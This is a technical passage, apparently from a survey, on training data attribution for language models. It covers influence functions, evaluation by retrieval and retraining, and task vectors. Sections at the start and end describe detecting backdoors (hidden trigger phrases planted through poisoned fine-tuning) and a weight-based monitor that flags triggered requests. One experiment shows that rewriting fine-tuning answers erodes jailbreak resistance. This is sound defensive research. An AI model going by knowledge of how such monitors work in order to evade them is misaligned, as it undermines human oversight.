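Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) adapt the Bayesian method for people who have the model but not its training data in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. They collect a small set of trusted examples on which the model behaves normally, sample the model's weights as above, and correlate the losses on these examples with the loss on the model's own answer to a new input. A low correlation suggests that the answer depends on something the model does not use on the trusted examples, such as a hidden trigger planted in training.

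Lyons Keenan and colleagues use correlation because the loss on anomalous inputs varies so much between samples that it can dominate the covariance. The method can flag a suspicious answer but cannot identify the training examples responsible.

### Choosing a method

For a fine-tuning set of several thousand examples, gradient similarity is a useful first test that takes little compute, and TracIn is worth adding if early checkpoints are available. MAGIC or a few retraining runs can check the most important claims. Methods that need a large index or a trained encoder become worthwhile with bigger datasets and many queries.

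| Method | Question it answers | Checkpoints | Retraining | Training data | Main memory or storage need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | What would one more step on this example do? | Final | None | Candidates | One gradient at a time |
| TracIn | How much did steps on this example change the behaviour during the run? | Several | None | Candidates | One gradient at a time |
| SOURCE | How would the run have ended with less weight on this example? | Several, from each segment | None | Full set | Curvature estimate for each segment |
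| MAGIC | The same, for one exact run | Enough to replay the run | None, but a backward pass through the run for each measure | Full set, in its original order | Saved weights and optimiser states |
| TRAK | What is the approximate leave-one-out effect, averaged over models? | Final, from each model | Several models, or checkpoints instead | Full set | k numbers per example and model |
| TrackStar | Which examples have the corrected gradients closest to the query's? | Final | None | Candidates | Index of projected gradients |
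| Reverse scoring | Which examples' losses change after training on the output? | Final | Short training on each output | Candidates | Two altered models |
| Influcoder | Which examples would gradient similarity rank highest? | Final | Encoder only | A sample for setup, then candidates | One short vector per example |
| Datamodels | How much does including this example matter in a random subset? | None | Thousands of runs or more | Full set | Subset lists and results |
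| STRIDE | Which few examples explain the simulated effects of subsets? | Final | Small corrections only | Full set | One correction per subset |
| Bayesian influence function | How does the behaviour shift, averaged over nearby weights? | Final | None, but noisy training steps | Candidates and training batches | One loss per example and step |

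## Checking whether the top-ranked examples caused the behaviour

All of these methods return a ranking, even when their approximations have failed or no small group of examples is responsible for the behaviour. Researchers therefore have to check the ranking against evidence from outside the calculation. The weakest check is to read the top examples. A stronger one is to test whether the method finds examples already known to be relevant, and a still stronger one is to remove a group of examples and retrain. The strongest check in common use is to test how well the method predicts the results of many random removals.

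### Reading the top examples

Reading the top-ranked examples takes little time and exposes obvious failures. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned models on a mixture of harmful and ordinary instructions, then asked for help with insider trading. DataInf, a fast approximation to the influence function, ranked advice about recycling paper first. LiSSA and the plain inner product of gradients both ranked an explanation of linear regression first. RepSim, which compares the model's activations on two texts and uses no gradients, ranked instructions for identity theft first.

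RepSim probably found the cause in this case and the other methods missed it, but a reader who concludes this from the examples is judging by resemblance. That would miss a cause that doesn't resemble the behaviour, such as the insecure code behind a model's praise for a dictator. People are also good at finding some connection between any two texts. One precaution is to mix the top-ranked examples with random ones and with the top-ranked examples for an unrelated query, then ask someone to sort them without knowing which are which. If they can't, the apparent connections are very weak evidence that the top-ranked examples caused the behaviour.

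### Retrieving examples known to be relevant

Researchers can label a set of relevant examples in advance instead of relying on the reader's judgement. They then score all the data and calculate the precision at k, which is the share of the top k examples that belong to the set. A random ranking's precision would on average equal the share of the whole dataset that is relevant, so a precision of 30% is far better than chance if 1% of the data is relevant and worse than chance if half of it is.

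The other standard comparison is with word search, usually a formula called BM25, which dates from 1994. For a query q and a text d, it adds up a contribution from each query word t that appears in the text:

$$\text{BM25}(q, d) = \sum_{t \in q} w_t \, \frac{n_t (k_1 + 1)}{n_t + k_1 (1 - b + b \, |d| / L)}$$

Here n_t is how often the word occurs in the text, |d| is the text's length, L is the average length, and k₁ and b are constants. The weight w_t is larger for rarer words. Each repeat of a word adds less to the score, and a long text needs more matches to get the same score. BM25 never uses the model, so if an attribution method can't beat it, the comparison gives no evidence that the method's gradients improve the search.

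#### The negative results of 2024

Li and colleagues mixed 20 harmful examples with varying numbers of ordinary ones and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on the mixtures using LoRA adapters. The table shows how often the top-ranked example was harmful when the query was a harmful answer. The ranges span the results of the three gradient methods.

| Share of harmful data | Llama-2, gradient methods | Llama-2, RepSim | Mistral, gradient methods | Mistral, RepSim |
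|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5–95.0% | 97.5% | 82.5–92.5% | 100% |
| 25% | 29.2–52.5% | 97.5% | 7.5–35.0% | 98.3% |
| 8% | 0.1–7.3% | 97.7% | 10.0–21.2% | 96.0% |

A random choice would have been right about 8% of the time, so all three gradient methods did worse than chance on Llama-2. Poor estimates alone would produce results near chance, so something must have favoured the ordinary examples. It may have been the length of their gradients, since the formula Li and colleagues give does not correct for it.

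The harmful examples mattered as a group. Llama-2 complied with 0.5% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on ordinary data alone, and with about 90% when the harmful examples were mixed in, so the low scores on this task reflect a real failure.

The other tests are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the models to classify emotions and expected the most influential examples for a query to come from the same emotion class. On Llama-2, the top example came from that class 27 to 33% of the time for the gradient methods and 88.5% for RepSim. But no one removed these examples to see whether they mattered more than the others, and an example from another class might teach the model just as much about the task. The gradient methods' results also varied widely between tasks, and on arithmetic problems they chose an example of the same type 94 to 99% of the time.

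Li and colleagues concluded that influence functions perform poorly on language models in most settings and called for alternatives. Their tests did not include EK-FAC. The tests also gave RepSim an advantage, because the relevant examples in every test resembled the query in subject or form.

#### Models trained with and without a property

Sindlinger and colleagues made the labels more trustworthy by first checking that the labelled data taught the model the property they were studying, such as a grammatical construction. They trained one GPT-2-type model on all the training sentences and another on only those without the property, using up to 5.6 billion tokens of text from Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed documents. Each query was a pair of sentences, one correct and one incorrect. The main analysis used only the pairs that the full model got right and the filtered model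 got wrong.

There were four grammatical properties:

- existential "there" with a quantifier ("There are few cars", but not "There are all cars")
- wh-islands ("Which girls ran?", but not "Which ran girls?")
- negative polarity items, words such as "anymore" that need a negation or something similar ("I'm not playing anymore", but not "I'm playing anymore")
- reflexives ("The boy hurt himself", but not "The boy hurt herself")

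They scored 5 million sentences with gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC, and ranked them by the contrast between the correct and the incorrect sentence. The table gives the precision among the ten top-ranked sentences for the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

| Property | Queries | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | 69 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% | Below the best method |
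| Wh-islands | 191 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% | About equal to the best method |
| Negative polarity items | 33 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% | Below the best method |
| Reflexives | 354 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% | 100% |

K-FAC came first on all four properties. BM25's perfect score on reflexives is less impressive because its search was nearly the same as the one used to label the data. Sindlinger and colleagues labelled sentences as relevant by searching for reflexive words, and the two sentences in a reflexive pair differ only in a word such as "himself", so the BM25 contrast searches for that word too. They also labelled negative polarity items by word search, but the two sentences in those pairs share the polarity item and differ in the negation, so BM25 searches for the wrong word.

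The labels also contain errors. In a hand-checked sample, 62% of the sentences that the wh-island filter flagged had the construction, and the filter missed 38% of those that did. For existential "there", 93% of the flagged sentences had the construction, and the filter missed 22%. Some of the attribution methods' correct results must therefore have been counted as misses, and some of their wrong results as hits.

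The results also depend on how a correct answer is defined. Sindlinger and colleagues compared the total log-probabilities of the two sentences, which penalises "himself" because their tokenizer splits it in two. When they divided the totals by length, 222 reflexive queries qualified and K-FAC's precision rose to 46.2%. For negative polarity items, only 8 queries were left and precision fell to 27.5%. The order of the three methods stayed the same.

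Many of the sentences counted as misses in the precision scores were still relevant to the grammar. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but its masculine pronoun refers back to "the boy", which could help a model to prefer "himself".

#### Tracing facts

For facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, Sindlinger and colleagues counted a training sentence as relevant if it mentioned both entities. The best precision among the top ten was 35% for the model trained on Common Corpus and 26% for one trained on Wikipedia. TrackStar did best, with K-FAC close behind. BM25 did worse, but only because the query contrasted a correct statement with an incorrect one. Subtracting "Paris is in Germany" from "Paris is in France" leaves BM25 searching only for "France". BM25 improved substantially when it searched for the correct statement alone, so a fair comparison should let each method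 use the form of query that suits it.

Earlier results on facts were also discouraging. According to Sindlinger and colleagues' summary, Tyler Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar was worse than BM25 at retrieving passages that state a fact. Laura Ruis and colleagues (2025) applied EK-FAC to models with 7 and 35 billion weights, and passages supporting the fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55% of cases. These results suggest that both methods are weak at finding passages that support a fact, but they count against the influence estimates only if the model learned the facts mainly from those passages.

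#### Harder distractors

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) built *DATE-LM*, a benchmark that compares attribution methods on three practical tasks: choosing training data, filtering out toxic or biased data, and tracing facts. For the first task, they train a model on the selected data and test its abilities. The other two are retrieval tests, and both include a control that many earlier tests lacked.

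In the filtering task, fewer than 100 unsafe examples are hidden among 10,000 ordinary conversations. In a harder version, the ordinary data also contains safe refusals of toxic requests. A method that only detects toxic subject matter will flag these too, and deleting them would remove the examples that teach the model to refuse. The attribution methods did substantially worse on this version. For facts, Jiao and colleagues paraphrase the evidence so that methods can't find it by matching wording.

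No method was best on every task in DATE-LM, and simple non-attribution methods, such as using a language model as a classifier, sometimes matched or beat the attribution methods. The rankings also depended on details of the test. Li and colleagues' test with 20 harmful examples had no refusals of harmful requests among the ordinary data, so it can't show whether RepSim would have distinguished such refusals from the harmful examples.

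### Removing a group and retraining

Removing the top-ranked examples and retraining the model tests whether they affected its behaviour, whether or not they look relevant, while a retrieval test only checks whether the method finds the examples researchers expected. Researchers remove a group of examples because the effect of one is usually too small to measure. They also need to retrain without other groups of the same size for comparison. Removing a random group shows how much of the change comes from having less data, and removing a group chosen by BM25 or a classifier shows whether a simpler method would have found examples with as large an effect.

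Dai and colleagues ran this test on grammar. They trained five models with 67 million weights on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and studied 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain the construction (about 2.5% of the data) and retrained. Each retrained model had the same initial weights, data order and settings as the model it was compared with. They measured accuracy on sentence pairs they had not used in the scoring.

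For all 15 phenomena and all five models, removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. Averaged over the models, the extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points across phenomena, with a median of about 12. This extra drop also exceeded the drop from removing the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked closest to the queries.

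The drop in accuracy was fairly specific to each phenomenon. Removing a phenomenon's own influential sentences lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, whereas removing those of another phenomenon lowered it by 0.3. Without this comparison, one could object that the method had simply found sentences useful for learning English in general. The largest drops were generally on phenomena that the models had hardly learned, such as one with an original accuracy of 31%, so they deserve less weight than the median.

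These results change how to interpret the low precision for reflexives. Sentences without the construction filled most of the top 60,000 for every phenomenon, and removing such sentences clearly harmed the models. Yet they would all count as errors under a retrieval test that accepts only sentences with the construction. For the five phenomena with enough sentences containing the construction, Dai and colleagues also removed 60,000 of those, which did less damage. However, they chose those sentences at random, so the comparison does not show that direct examples matter less than indirect ones of the same rank.

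This study makes the conclusion Li and colleagues reached in 2024 look too broad. EK-FAC, with a contrast averaged over hundreds of sentence pairs, did find data that mattered. But the study used small models trained from scratch on one corpus, and grammar can be measured unusually cleanly. The nearest equivalent for emergent misalignment is Paulo and colleagues' experiment on bad career advice, where removing the top-ranked fifth of the data lowered the rate of misaligned answers by only about five percentage points. Kowal and colleagues also reduced unwanted traits by removing top-ranked examples.

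### Why one retraining proves little

Two models trained on the same data can behave differently because their random seeds differ. Comparing one original model with one model retrained without the top-ranked examples therefore doesn't separate the effect of removing those examples from the effect of chance.

Suppose that removing a group of examples lowers the rate of misaligned answers by 2 percentage points on average, and that the rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between one run with the examples and one without them then has a standard deviation of 3√2 ≈ 4.2 points. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the rate will appear to rise after the removal in 32% of such comparisons. With twelve runs for each condition, as in the career advice experiment, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and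 the rate will appear to rise in only 5% of comparisons.

Using the same seed for both runs helps when the runs stay similar, but removing examples changes which ones share a batch, and small differences early in training can grow. Dai and colleagues matched the seeds and still repeated the comparison five times. If there were no real effect, the chance of all five pairs differing in the predicted direction would be 1 in 32, so five pairs are about the minimum for a claim about a single phenomenon.

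Sindlinger and colleagues used one seed. The full and filtered models had the same initial weights but read their data in different orders. For Wikipedia facts, 261 answers changed from right to wrong when the supporting sentences were missing, and 158 changed from wrong to right. Sindlinger and colleagues explain the gains by competition between answers. A model that has seen little about Warsaw, for example, may stop choosing it as the capital of the Czech Republic and choose Prague instead. Chance could also explain some of the gains. If chance produced all 158 gains and an equal number of losses, the filtering would have caused only about 100 of the 261 losses. The attribution methods would then have been tested on many facts whose loss had little to do with the removed sentences, which would make their precision look worse than it was.

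The problem is clearer in the smallest models. With 68 million training tokens, accuracy on reflexives rose from 58.1% to 61.7% when the reflexives were removed. Sindlinger and colleagues acknowledge that using a single seed is a limitation and attribute it to computing costs.

#### Attribution to a distribution of runs

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, propose changing the target. Let f(D, s) be the behaviour measure after training on dataset D with seed s. For a fixed dataset, f has a whole distribution of values, one for each seed, and the aim of distributional attribution is to predict how this distribution changes when the data changes. The simplest summary is the change in the mean when one removes a group S:

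$$\Delta(S) = \mathbb{E}_s[f(D \setminus S, s)] - \mathbb{E}_s[f(D, s)]$$

The mean rate of misaligned answers across training runs can hide important effects of removing examples. Suppose half of the runs on a dataset produce a model that gives misaligned answers 80% of the time, and the other half produce one that never does. If some examples are then removed, every run produces a model with a rate of 40%. The mean is unchanged, but a developer who trains only one model no longer has a 50% chance of getting one with a rate of 80%.

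Mlodozeniec and colleagues also found a new justification for influence functions, which they call "secretly distributional". They derive the formula as a limit of unrolling, without needing the loss to be convex. On this view, an influence score reflects the distribution of training runs, so it may be a decent estimate even when it fails to predict the result of one retraining. But a score that also disagrees with the average of many retrained models is wrong as a prediction of that average.

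Seeds affect the path that training takes through weight space as well as the model's behaviour, which matters when researchers try to identify a weight direction with a behaviour.

### The linear datamodeling score

Removing the top-ranked group tests only one end of the ranking. The linear datamodeling score, which Park and colleagues introduced together with TRAK, tests all the scores at once. As with datamodels, one trains a model on each of m random subsets S_j, usually of equal size, and records the behaviour measure f_j. Averaging f_j over several seeds makes it more reliable. The attribution method predicts each result by adding up the scores τ_i of the examples in the subset:

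$$g_j = \sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i$$

A positive score must mean that including the example raises f. The linear datamodeling score is the Spearman correlation between predictions and results, which compares only their ranks. When there are no ties,

$$\text{LDS} = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_{j=1}^{m} (\operatorname{rank} g_j - \operatorname{rank} f_j)^2}{m(m^2 - 1)}$$

A value of 1 means that the method puts all the subsets in the right order, and random scores would get 0 on average. If there are many queries, the overall value is the mean of the values for each query.

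The model of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 is a small example, with its weight as the behaviour measure. At the full dataset's mean of 4, the influence function gives the four numbers scores of −3, −2, −1 and 6. For comparison, a faulty method that finds the correct sizes but loses the signs would give scores of 3, 2, 1 and 6. The subsets are the six possible pairs of numbers.

| Training pair | True weight | Prediction from influence scores | Prediction without signs |
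|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | −5 | 5 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 2.5 | −3 | 3 |
| 1 and 10 | 5.5 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 and 10 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 and 10 | 6.5 | 5 | 7 |

The influence function puts the pairs in the right order, so its score is 1. It underestimated the effect of every removal by a quarter, but the linear datamodeling score does not depend on scale. The faulty method gets four of the six ranks wrong by two places each. The squared differences add up to 16, so its score is 1 − 96/210 ≈ 0.54. This score is respectable even though the method has the wrong sign for three of the four examples, because the 10 dominates the results and the method gets it right.

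Chance also limits how high the score can go. If seeds add as much variance to the results as the choice of subset does, even perfect predictions have an ordinary correlation of only about 0.71 with the results of single runs. Averaging four seeds per subset raises the limit to 0.89. Researchers who report a low score, such as the rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.18 for STRIDE, should ideally report this limit too, so that readers can tell how much of the shortfall comes from the method.

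The subsets also have to be small enough for the behaviour to vary between models. If every subset contained half of the career advice data, all the models would probably be about equally misaligned, and the differences between them would be mostly noise that no method could predict.

As Jiao and colleagues point out, the linear datamodeling score requires retraining a model hundreds of times, so people have used it only on fairly small language models. The score is more manageable to compute for fine-tuning. If each run takes ten minutes, 200 subsets take about 33 hours on one processor, or about 133 hours with four seeds per subset.

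### Rewriting influential examples

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote influential examples instead of deleting them, keeping the prompts and replacing the answers. They studied abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer, in four models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They measured this by the average log-probability of suitable abstentions on 300 questions. They ranked the fine-tuning data using EK-FAC and selected the top 2.5%, which should strengthen abstention if given more weight, and the bottom 2.5%, which should weaken it.

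Luo and colleagues first tested the scores' direct predictions by deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight. The effects were weak and unstable, and some were the opposite of what the scores predicted. Other weights did not produce a consistent pattern either. These results agree more with the pessimism of Li and colleagues than with the results on grammar.

They then replaced the answers with abstentions. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after fine-tuning.

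| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Top-ranked examples rewritten | Bottom-ranked examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Rewriting the selected examples always affected abstention more than rewriting random ones, although the difference was small for the bottom-ranked examples in Gemma. Rewriting answers to discourage abstention reduced it. When the rewrites encouraged abstention, overall accuracy stayed close to the original, so the models were not simply refusing everything, but they did abstain more often on questions they should have answered. In OLMo2-1B, rewriting examples selected by EK-FAC had a larger lasting effect than rewriting those selected by TRAK, gradient similarity or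 a linear classifier on activations.

The one-step formula suggests why rewriting has more effect than deletion. To first order, deleting an example only removes the influence of its original answer, while rewriting it also adds the influence of the new answer. If the original answer had an influence of −0.1 on abstention and the new one has +2, deletion raises the abstention measure by 0.1 and rewriting raises it by 2.1. When Luo and colleagues recalculated the scores with the new answers, keeping the model fixed, the scores rose sharply, and those of the bottom-ranked examples changed from negative to positive.

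A successful rewrite therefore shows that training on these prompts can strongly affect the behaviour, but not that the original answers caused it. In the insecure-code data, for instance, replacing some of the vulnerable answers with secure ones would combine the effect of losing the old answers with the effect of adding new ones. Deleting the same examples in a separate set of runs would help to separate the two effects.

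Choosing the top-ranked examples mattered less in one of the safety tests. Luo and colleagues rewrote answers in OLMo2-7B's data to discourage refusals. On one set of jailbreak prompts, the safety score fell from 0.79 to 0.33 when they rewrote top-ranked examples and to 0.35 when they rewrote random ones. On another benchmark, HarmBench, it fell from 0.84 to 0.42 with top-ranked examples and to 0.63 with random ones. Random rewriting is an essential control because the new answers can have a large effect whichever examples they replace.

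### Where the failures come from

If one estimator fails and another succeeds with the same query and data, the first estimator is at fault. On wh-islands, TrackStar had a precision of 15.4% and K-FAC 50.4%, so the data did contain relevant sentences. Scaling every gradient to the same length can also cause errors. In the Wikipedia experiment, 22% of K-FAC's top ten sentences for facts were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues think that scaling gives a single mention too much weight in very short texts.

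Two of the three explanations that Li and colleagues give for their results concern the estimator: errors in approximating the inverse Hessian and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged. The PBRF avoids the convergence problem, but it doesn't describe the result of retraining.

Their third explanation, which they consider the most fundamental, is that influence functions measure changes in the weights, which need not match changes in behaviour. This objection seems misdirected, because the influence function multiplies the change in the weights by the gradient of f, so to first order a change that doesn't affect f adds nothing to the influence. The objection is sound if f is a poor measure of the behaviour, as the loss on one harmful answer, which Li and colleagues used, often is.

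If the same estimator improves with a different query, the original behaviour measure was at fault. For reflexives and negative polarity items, K-FAC was much more precise with the contrast than with the correct sentence alone. For existential "there", wh-islands and facts, the contrast made little difference. The weak effects of reweighting in the abstention experiment could also come partly from the measure, because the log-probability of 300 given answers differs from how often a model abstains on new questions.

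In other cases there may be no responsible example. Removing the sentences that mentioned both entities of a fact, along with many that mentioned only one, lowered the Wikipedia model's accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Among K-FAC's top ten sentences for these facts, 66% mentioned just one entity and 19% both. Sentences with only one entity are far more common, and they may teach a model which answers are likely in general. Between 4 and 9% of the top sentences stated the same relation for a different entity, such as the capital of another country.

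If a behaviour comes from thousands of small contributions, a better Hessian approximation won't reveal a single source. Researchers can test for this before comparing methods by removing all the examples expected to be responsible and retraining with several seeds. If the behaviour persists, a method's failure to retrieve those examples may not be an error.

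## Obtaining a weight direction for a behaviour

All the training examples together moved the model's weights, and researchers can study that movement directly even when no small group of examples is responsible for a behaviour. They can obtain a candidate weight direction for the behaviour in several ways, but each also captures unrelated changes.

### Task vectors

The simplest candidate is the task vector, the whole weight update. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, add a multiple of it to a model's weights:

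$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \lambda \tau$$

Calculating τ requires only the weights before and after fine-tuning, so anyone can do it for an open model without seeing the training data. If θ is the original model, λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned model and a negative λ moves the weights in the opposite direction.

Ilharco and colleagues made GPT-2 Large less toxic by fine-tuning it on abusive online comments, which made it more toxic, and then subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model. They checked general ability by measuring perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts the text better.

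| Model | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Original minus the task vector | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Original plus a random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained to make toxic comments less likely | 0.0% | over 10 billion |

The random vector changed nothing measurable, so the effect came from the direction and not merely from moving the weights that far.

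A task vector contains everything that fine-tuning changed. For the models trained on insecure code, this includes writing Python, copying the dataset's style, and the effects of one random seed. Subtracting the vector undoes all of these changes. The toxic task vector presumably also contains the informal style of comment sections, and perplexity on Wikipedia text would hardly show that a model had lost that style.

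After one step of gradient descent on the whole dataset, a task vector is exactly the negative gradient times the learning rate. The proof in *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) starts from this fact. *Model Merging* (2026) reports that in vision models the gradient from the first pass through the data still dominates the update after many passes.

But adding half of a task vector is different from training with half the learning rate. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) compares the two for a run of several steps:

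$$\lambda \tau \approx -\lambda \eta \, G + \lambda \eta^2 C, \qquad \tau_{\lambda \eta} \approx -\lambda \eta \, G + \lambda^2 \eta^2 C$$

G is the sum of the batch gradients at the starting weights, and C corrects for how the gradients change as the weights move. Suppose the one-weight model from earlier starts at 0 and trains on the numbers 1 and 3 with a learning rate of 0.25. It moves to 0.5 and then to 1.75, so half of its task vector is 0.875. With half the learning rate, it would end at 0.9375. The gap is small here but grows with the learning rate, so a model at λ = 0.5 may not behave like one trained with half the learning rate.

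### Subtracting an opposite fine-tune

Researchers can remove much of the irrelevant content with a second fine-tune. They train one copy of the model on answers that show the behaviour and another on answers to the same prompts that show its opposite, then take the difference:

$$d = \theta_{\text{bad}} - \theta_{\text{good}} = \tau_{\text{bad}} - \tau_{\text{good}}$$

The original weights cancel, and so does anything both runs learned. For example, a model might have two weights, where the first controls how often it formats answers as numbered lists and the second controls how often it gives harmful advice. Both datasets consist of numbered lists.

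| | Formatting | Harmful advice |
|---|---|---|
| Update from harmful answers | 6 | 2 |
| Update from harmless answers | 6 | −1 |
| Difference | 0 | 3 |

The harmful update has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with the harmful-advice axis, because most of the update reflects formatting. Subtracting the harmless update leaves a difference that lies exactly along the axis. If only half of the harmless answers were numbered lists and their update were (3, −1), the difference would be (3, 3), with a cosine of 0.71. Subtraction therefore cancels the formatting component only to the extent that the datasets match.

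Subtracting one update from the other does not cancel chance effects. If each run adds random movement of the same length in unrelated directions, the difference contains about 1.4 times as much random movement as either update. The difference also includes what the model learned from the harmless data. In the table, a third of the difference's length comes from the harmless run, so moving the weights along d partly makes the model unlearn good advice.

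The result depends on which model researchers apply the difference to. In *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained one LoRA adapter for LLaMA-7B on ordinary instruction data and another on untruthful answers to the same instructions. Subtracting λ times the untruthful adapter from the ordinary one made the text repetitive once λ exceeded 0.6. The two-weight example suggests why. With λ = 1, the subtraction leaves (6, −1) − (6, 2) = (0, −3), which removes the formatting along with the harm. In a real adapter, the lost part would include the ability to follow instructions. Subtracting d from the harmless model would instead give (6, −4), which keeps the formatting.

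Hu and colleagues instead split the untruthful adapter before subtracting it. For each row of the matrix, they take the direction halfway between the two adapters as the shared ability, and keep only what is perpendicular to it:

$$s = \frac{\tau_{\text{good}}}{\|\tau_{\text{good}}\|} + \frac{\tau_{\text{bad}}}{\|\tau_{\text{bad}}\|}, \qquad e = \tau_{\text{bad}} - \frac{\tau_{\text{bad}} \cdot s}{\|s\|^2} \, s$$

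In the example, e is about (−0.12, 1.52), so it points almost entirely in the harmful-advice direction. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this method raised multiple-choice accuracy from 33.3% to 36.0%, while plain subtraction reached 33.5% at its best setting. With an adapter trained on toxic data, the method cut toxic answers from 12.5% to 6.0% of 200 answers. These gains are modest, but the text stayed fluent as λ increased.

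#### Matched sets and neutral controls

With more than two matched datasets, researchers can split an update further. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained six adapters on brief reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. Each adapter learned replies written from the perspective of someone with a different belief about themselves: that they are worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the positive counterpart of one of these. The prompts were identical, so the six updates differ mainly because of the belief. They split the updates into a part common to all six, a part that distinguishes negative from positive beliefs, and a part specific to each belief.

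They then removed the specific part from each adapter and gave the model a questionnaire. In Llama-3.1-8B, among answers with the right tone (negative or positive), the share that matched the trained belief fell from 51.1% to 44.8%, compared with 33.3% by chance. Removing the specific part of another belief with the same tone lowered it only to 49.9%. The specific part therefore carries some of the belief, but most of the model's preference for that belief remained without it.

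Fine-tuning on neutral data can have its own effect on behaviour, so subtracting a neutral fine-tune instead of an opposite one can bias the direction. Wu and colleagues also trained on emotionally neutral replies, which raised the share of answers expressing worthiness by 14 to 24 percentage points in three models. Subtracting the weight update from that training would add a push towards worthlessness to every direction computed with it.

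A neutral baseline can also contain some of the behaviour. If fine-tuning has changed the model on neutral prompts too, subtracting that change removes part of the signal. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes this problem for activation directions. It could also happen with emergent misalignment, because that behaviour appears in answers to ordinary questions.

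### The gradient of the behaviour measure

Another candidate is the gradient ∇f(θ) of the behaviour measure at the current weights. Computing it requires only the prompts and answers that define f, with no fine-tuning.

If f is the mean log-probability of a set of harmful answers, ∇f points along the first full-batch training step on those answers, which is the start of a task vector. If f is the mean log-probability of harmful answers minus that of harmless ones, ∇f points along the initial difference between fine-tuning on the harmful answers and fine-tuning on the harmless ones. ∇f therefore also reflects anything else that raises f, such as shared wording or answer length.

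The gradient also does not account for how changing the weights affects the model's other behaviour. Moving along H⁻¹∇f instead raises f by a given amount with the smallest increase in training loss. Influence functions compare this same vector with each training gradient, so anyone who has computed influence scores with EK-FAC already has it.

Both versions are accurate only near the current weights. Recalculating the gradient at every step keeps it accurate but does not protect the model's other abilities. When this method was used to make toxic text less likely (last row of the toxicity table), it eliminated toxic outputs, but the model also lost its ability to predict ordinary text. This training has no natural stopping point because a text can always be made less probable, whereas a task vector has a fixed length.

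### Singular vectors and "Watch the Weights"

The constructions so far require a fine-tuning run of one's own or a definition of the behaviour, or they treat the whole update as one direction. Singular value decomposition splits an update into separate directions without any data. It writes the update to each weight matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i \, u_i v_i^\top$$

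The u_i are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the v_i. The singular values σ_i are positive or zero, ordered from largest to smallest. For an input a, each piece changes the layer's output by σ_i u_i (v_i · a). For example, if ΔW has the rows (3, 0) and (4, 0), it has one piece, with σ = 5, u = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (1, 0). The input (2, 7) then changes the output by 5 · 2 · u = (6, 8). As in a rank-1 adapter, u alone is only an activation direction.

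*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses the leading vectors u_i to find out what fine-tuning added to a model whose training data is secret. The paper argues that these vectors should be informative because, if training repeatedly adjusts a matrix to one fixed input v, every gradient has the form gvᵀ and the whole update has rank 1. A backdoor, a hidden trigger phrase that makes the model comply with harmful requests, comes close to this case because the same phrase recurs throughout the poisoned data. The argument is only suggestive, since the input to each matrix in a deep network shifts during training.

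#### How the monitor works

In each layer, the method uses the output matrix of the attention block and the last matrix of the MLP block, the two matrices that write directly to the model's running activations. It takes the top 20 vectors u_i from the update to each matrix, which gives 40 directions per layer, and leaves out the last three layers for numerical stability.

Zhong and Raghunathan then run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations, up to 50,000 in the backdoor tests. For each direction u_i, they compute its cosine similarity with the layer's activations at every token and record the lowest and highest values. They record both because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary. If any token in a new conversation falls outside one of these ranges, the monitor flags the conversation and widens the range.

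After n − 1 ordinary conversations, the chance that the next one sets a new minimum or maximum on a given direction is 2/n. With t directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations, this bound is 4%, and the measured rates were lower.

#### Detection results

The table gives the share of triggered requests that the monitor flagged, first after reading the prompt alone and then after the model had answered.

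| Backdoored models | Flagged from prompt | Flagged after answer | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four types of trigger | 97–100% | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| LoRA, several triggers at once | 27% | 67% | 0.2% |
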